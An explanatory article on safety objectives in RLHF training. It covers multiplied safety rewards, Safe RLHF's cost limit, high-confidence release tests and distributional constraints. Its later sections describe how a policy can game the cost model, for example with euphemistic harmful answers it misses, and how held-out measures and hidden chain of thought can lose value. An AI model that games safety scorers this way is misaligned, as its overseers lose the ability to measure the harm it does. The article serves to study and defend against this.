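For the email request, the instructions now earn 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the explanation 0.36 and the refusal 0.1. The explanation earns the most, but the instructions still earn more than the refusal. As with multiplied rewards in control tasks, the reward itself acts as the penalty weight. Here that weight is the instructions' helpfulness of 0.9, just below the 1 needed for the refusal to beat the instructions.

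Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but the formula sets no minimum safety score. An answer can earn a reward unless its safety score is zero. In practice, the result depends largely on whether the model can find a good safe alternative. The helpfulness score therefore also credits indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a lawful way to reach the user's goal. If the explanation were the best safe answer and had a helpfulness of only 0.15, the product of its two scores would be 0.135, and the instructions would earn the higher reward.

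The main evaluation compared a model trained on when to refuse with one trained to give safe-completions. Their training was otherwise the same. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use, four times per prompt, and a reasoning model graded the answers. Safe-completion training improved safety on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left it about the same on the rest. On malicious prompts, it made the safe answers more helpful by over 1 point on a four-point scale.

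People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. OpenAI's released models showed a similar pattern in a test with biology prompts, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. However, these two models differ in much more than their safety training.

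The controlled comparison is good evidence that rewarding safe partial answers works better than rewarding refusals. It doesn't show that multiplying the scores is better than using a weighted sum or a separate limit, because OpenAI didn't compare it with either.

### A cost model with a limit

Dai and colleagues kept the two scores apart. They wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They therefore limited the average instead:

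$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here $d$ is a safety margin, and a larger $d$ makes the constraint stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

The effect of a limit on the email request depends on the other prompts. Suppose a tenth of all prompts are of this kind, the rest lead to no harm, and the cost is $1-s$. With a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, the model can give the instructions every time, because they raise the average only to 0.08. With a limit of 0.01, the general explanation is the best answer. With a limit of 0.05, the best policy chooses at random, giving the instructions in 57% of cases and the explanation in the rest.

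The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, according to human labels. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share fell to 2.45%. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The drop therefore reflects the whole procedure, including the new data.

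In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's limit against seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. They loosely call the use of fixed weights "reward shaping". Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better on both but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

This is a fairer test than most in robotics, because both designs used the same cost model and seven penalty weights were tried. But a multiplier that has settled is a fixed weight, so its advantage must come from changing the weight during training, from a final weight between the ones tested, or from chance. A finer search between 0.5 and 5, with repeated runs, would help distinguish these explanations.

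### What the average permits on a single prompt

The cost in Safe RLHF can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 19 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 15, the average is −0.2, and the constraint holds with $d = 0$. Counting only the positive part of each cost, as in the speeding car example, would raise the average to 0.75.

The average also depends on which prompts users send. A limit that holds when one prompt in 20 is dangerous may not hold for a malicious user who sends only dangerous prompts.

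Later methods change different parts of Safe RLHF, and several still constrain the average violation score. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the same Lagrangian training to models that also take images.

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess of the average cost over the limit, as P3O does for robots. They state that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a weight of $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. With rewards of both signs, the average rewards of two policies can differ by $2R_{\max}$, so the weight should be twice as large. In practice they use a moderate weight not derived from the theorem. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, but it also used the new cost model, so the preference can't be attributed to the new penalty alone. Despite the word "certifiable" in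 the title, Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the method enforces safety only on average and not for each answer.

### A test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. An average measured on a finite set of prompts may satisfy the limit by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

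1. Set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. Train on the rest under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average.
3. Let the trained model answer the reserved prompts, and calculate an upper bound on its average cost that holds with probability $1-\delta$.
4. Release the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

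For $n$ reserved prompts with average cost $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the bound is

$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{1-\delta}$ is about 1.28 for $\delta = 0.1$ and large $n$. Suppose the average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is 0. With 4,000 prompts the bound is about −0.1, and the model passes. With 400 prompts the bound is about 0.12, and the same model fails because the data are too few.

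In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned a model whose average cost was too high. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to conclude that the failure rate is below about 10%. Every model also passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects bad models. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 test prompts and judged HC-RLHF more harmless than Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

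The guarantee covers the average cost on prompts like those in the training data, as measured by the cost model that the policy trained against. It doesn't cover individual answers, errors in the cost model or new kinds of attack. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase their requests to evade detection.

### Controlling the distribution of harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's answers do not exceed, so that $Q_\pi(0.95)$ marks the edge of the worst 5%. Ideally, the trained policy would have a lower cost than the original model at every $q$, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. Their method, RAD, requires a minimum amount of improvement:

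$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

This requirement is weaker than dominance, because the integral ignores every $q$ at which the new policy is worse. Suppose training lowers the cost by 1 across the best 95% of the distribution and raises it by 15 across the worst 5%. The integral is 0.95, which satisfies a requirement of 0.5 although the worst answers have become far more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues therefore also allow weights on $q$. If all the weight is on the worst 5%, the requirement applies only to the tail, as with CVaR. They report that RAD is more harmless than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark of attacks unlike the training data, and that its helpfulness is competitive.

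Tail criteria can also apply to the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of answers. If the reward includes helpfulness, that fraction contains useless answers as well as harmful ones, so the criterion is not specific to safety.

Other methods change when the constraint applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates an answer. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps every policy used during training within the limit, with high probability. Its bound on the number of human judgements grows with the inverse eighth power of the permitted error, so halving that error can multiply the bound by 256.

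### How training exploits errors in the score

All the training methods above push the policy towards answers that score well, including answers whose scores are wrong. Suppose that before training, a cost model flags 99 out of 100 harmful answers and misses one that uses euphemisms. During training, the 99 lose reward for their harm, while the euphemistic answer keeps its helpfulness score without a penalty. The policy therefore learns to produce more answers of that kind. They may eventually make up most of its harmful answers, and the cost model would then miss most of the harm even though it has not changed.

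A separate limit does not prevent a policy from using euphemisms to lower its measured cost without making its answers less harmful. At each update, a Lagrangian method trains the policy on $R - \lambda C$, as a penalty does. Once the measured cost falls to the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ stops rising and the constraint appears to be satisfied. Multiplying the reward by a safety score has the same problem, because a harmful answer mistakenly scored 1 keeps its full reward. Under switching, a harmful answer to an untagged prompt also keeps its full reward if its safety score is mistakenly above the threshold.

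False alarms distort training too. If a cost model penalises refusals that contain the word "dangerous", the policy may learn to leave out useful warnings.

Developers can slow this process. The term that keeps the policy close to the starting model limits how far training can exploit the scorer's errors, and Meta used it partly for that reason. Meta and Dai et al. both also collected new human judgements between rounds to train their scorers on the policy's latest answers. But each new scorer has its own errors, which training starts to exploit.

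### A measure kept out of training

A held-out measure of harm, which the policy never trains against, can show whether the training cost has become misleading. If the training cost falls while the held-out measure stays the same, the policy has probably learned to lower the cost without becoming safer.

Meta also checked its models with a more general reward model trained on public data, and had not yet seen its scores diverge from those of the reward models used in training. However, Llama 2-Chat's advantage over ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward models judged the comparison than when GPT-4 did, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4.

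A held-out measure reveals less when it shares the training score's errors. Dai and colleagues evaluated their policies with a "unified" cost model not used in policy training, but it had learned from the same crowdworkers' judgements as the training models, so it probably shared some of their errors. The human labels behind the figure of 2.45% are a stronger check. HC-RLHF's final test uses held-out prompts but the same cost model as training, so it can detect a policy that does well only on familiar prompts, but not one that has learned to exploit the cost model's errors.

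The same idea applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI says in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026) that it does not show the chain of thought to automated graders during reinforcement learning.

Developers can make a measure less reliable even if they keep it out of the reward. If a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest held-out score, the choice favours versions whose harm the measure misses. This pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training updates, but it grows with every comparison. A developer who trains on failures found with the measure also needs fresh prompts and judgements to tell whether the model has become safer or has only learned to avoid those particular failures.
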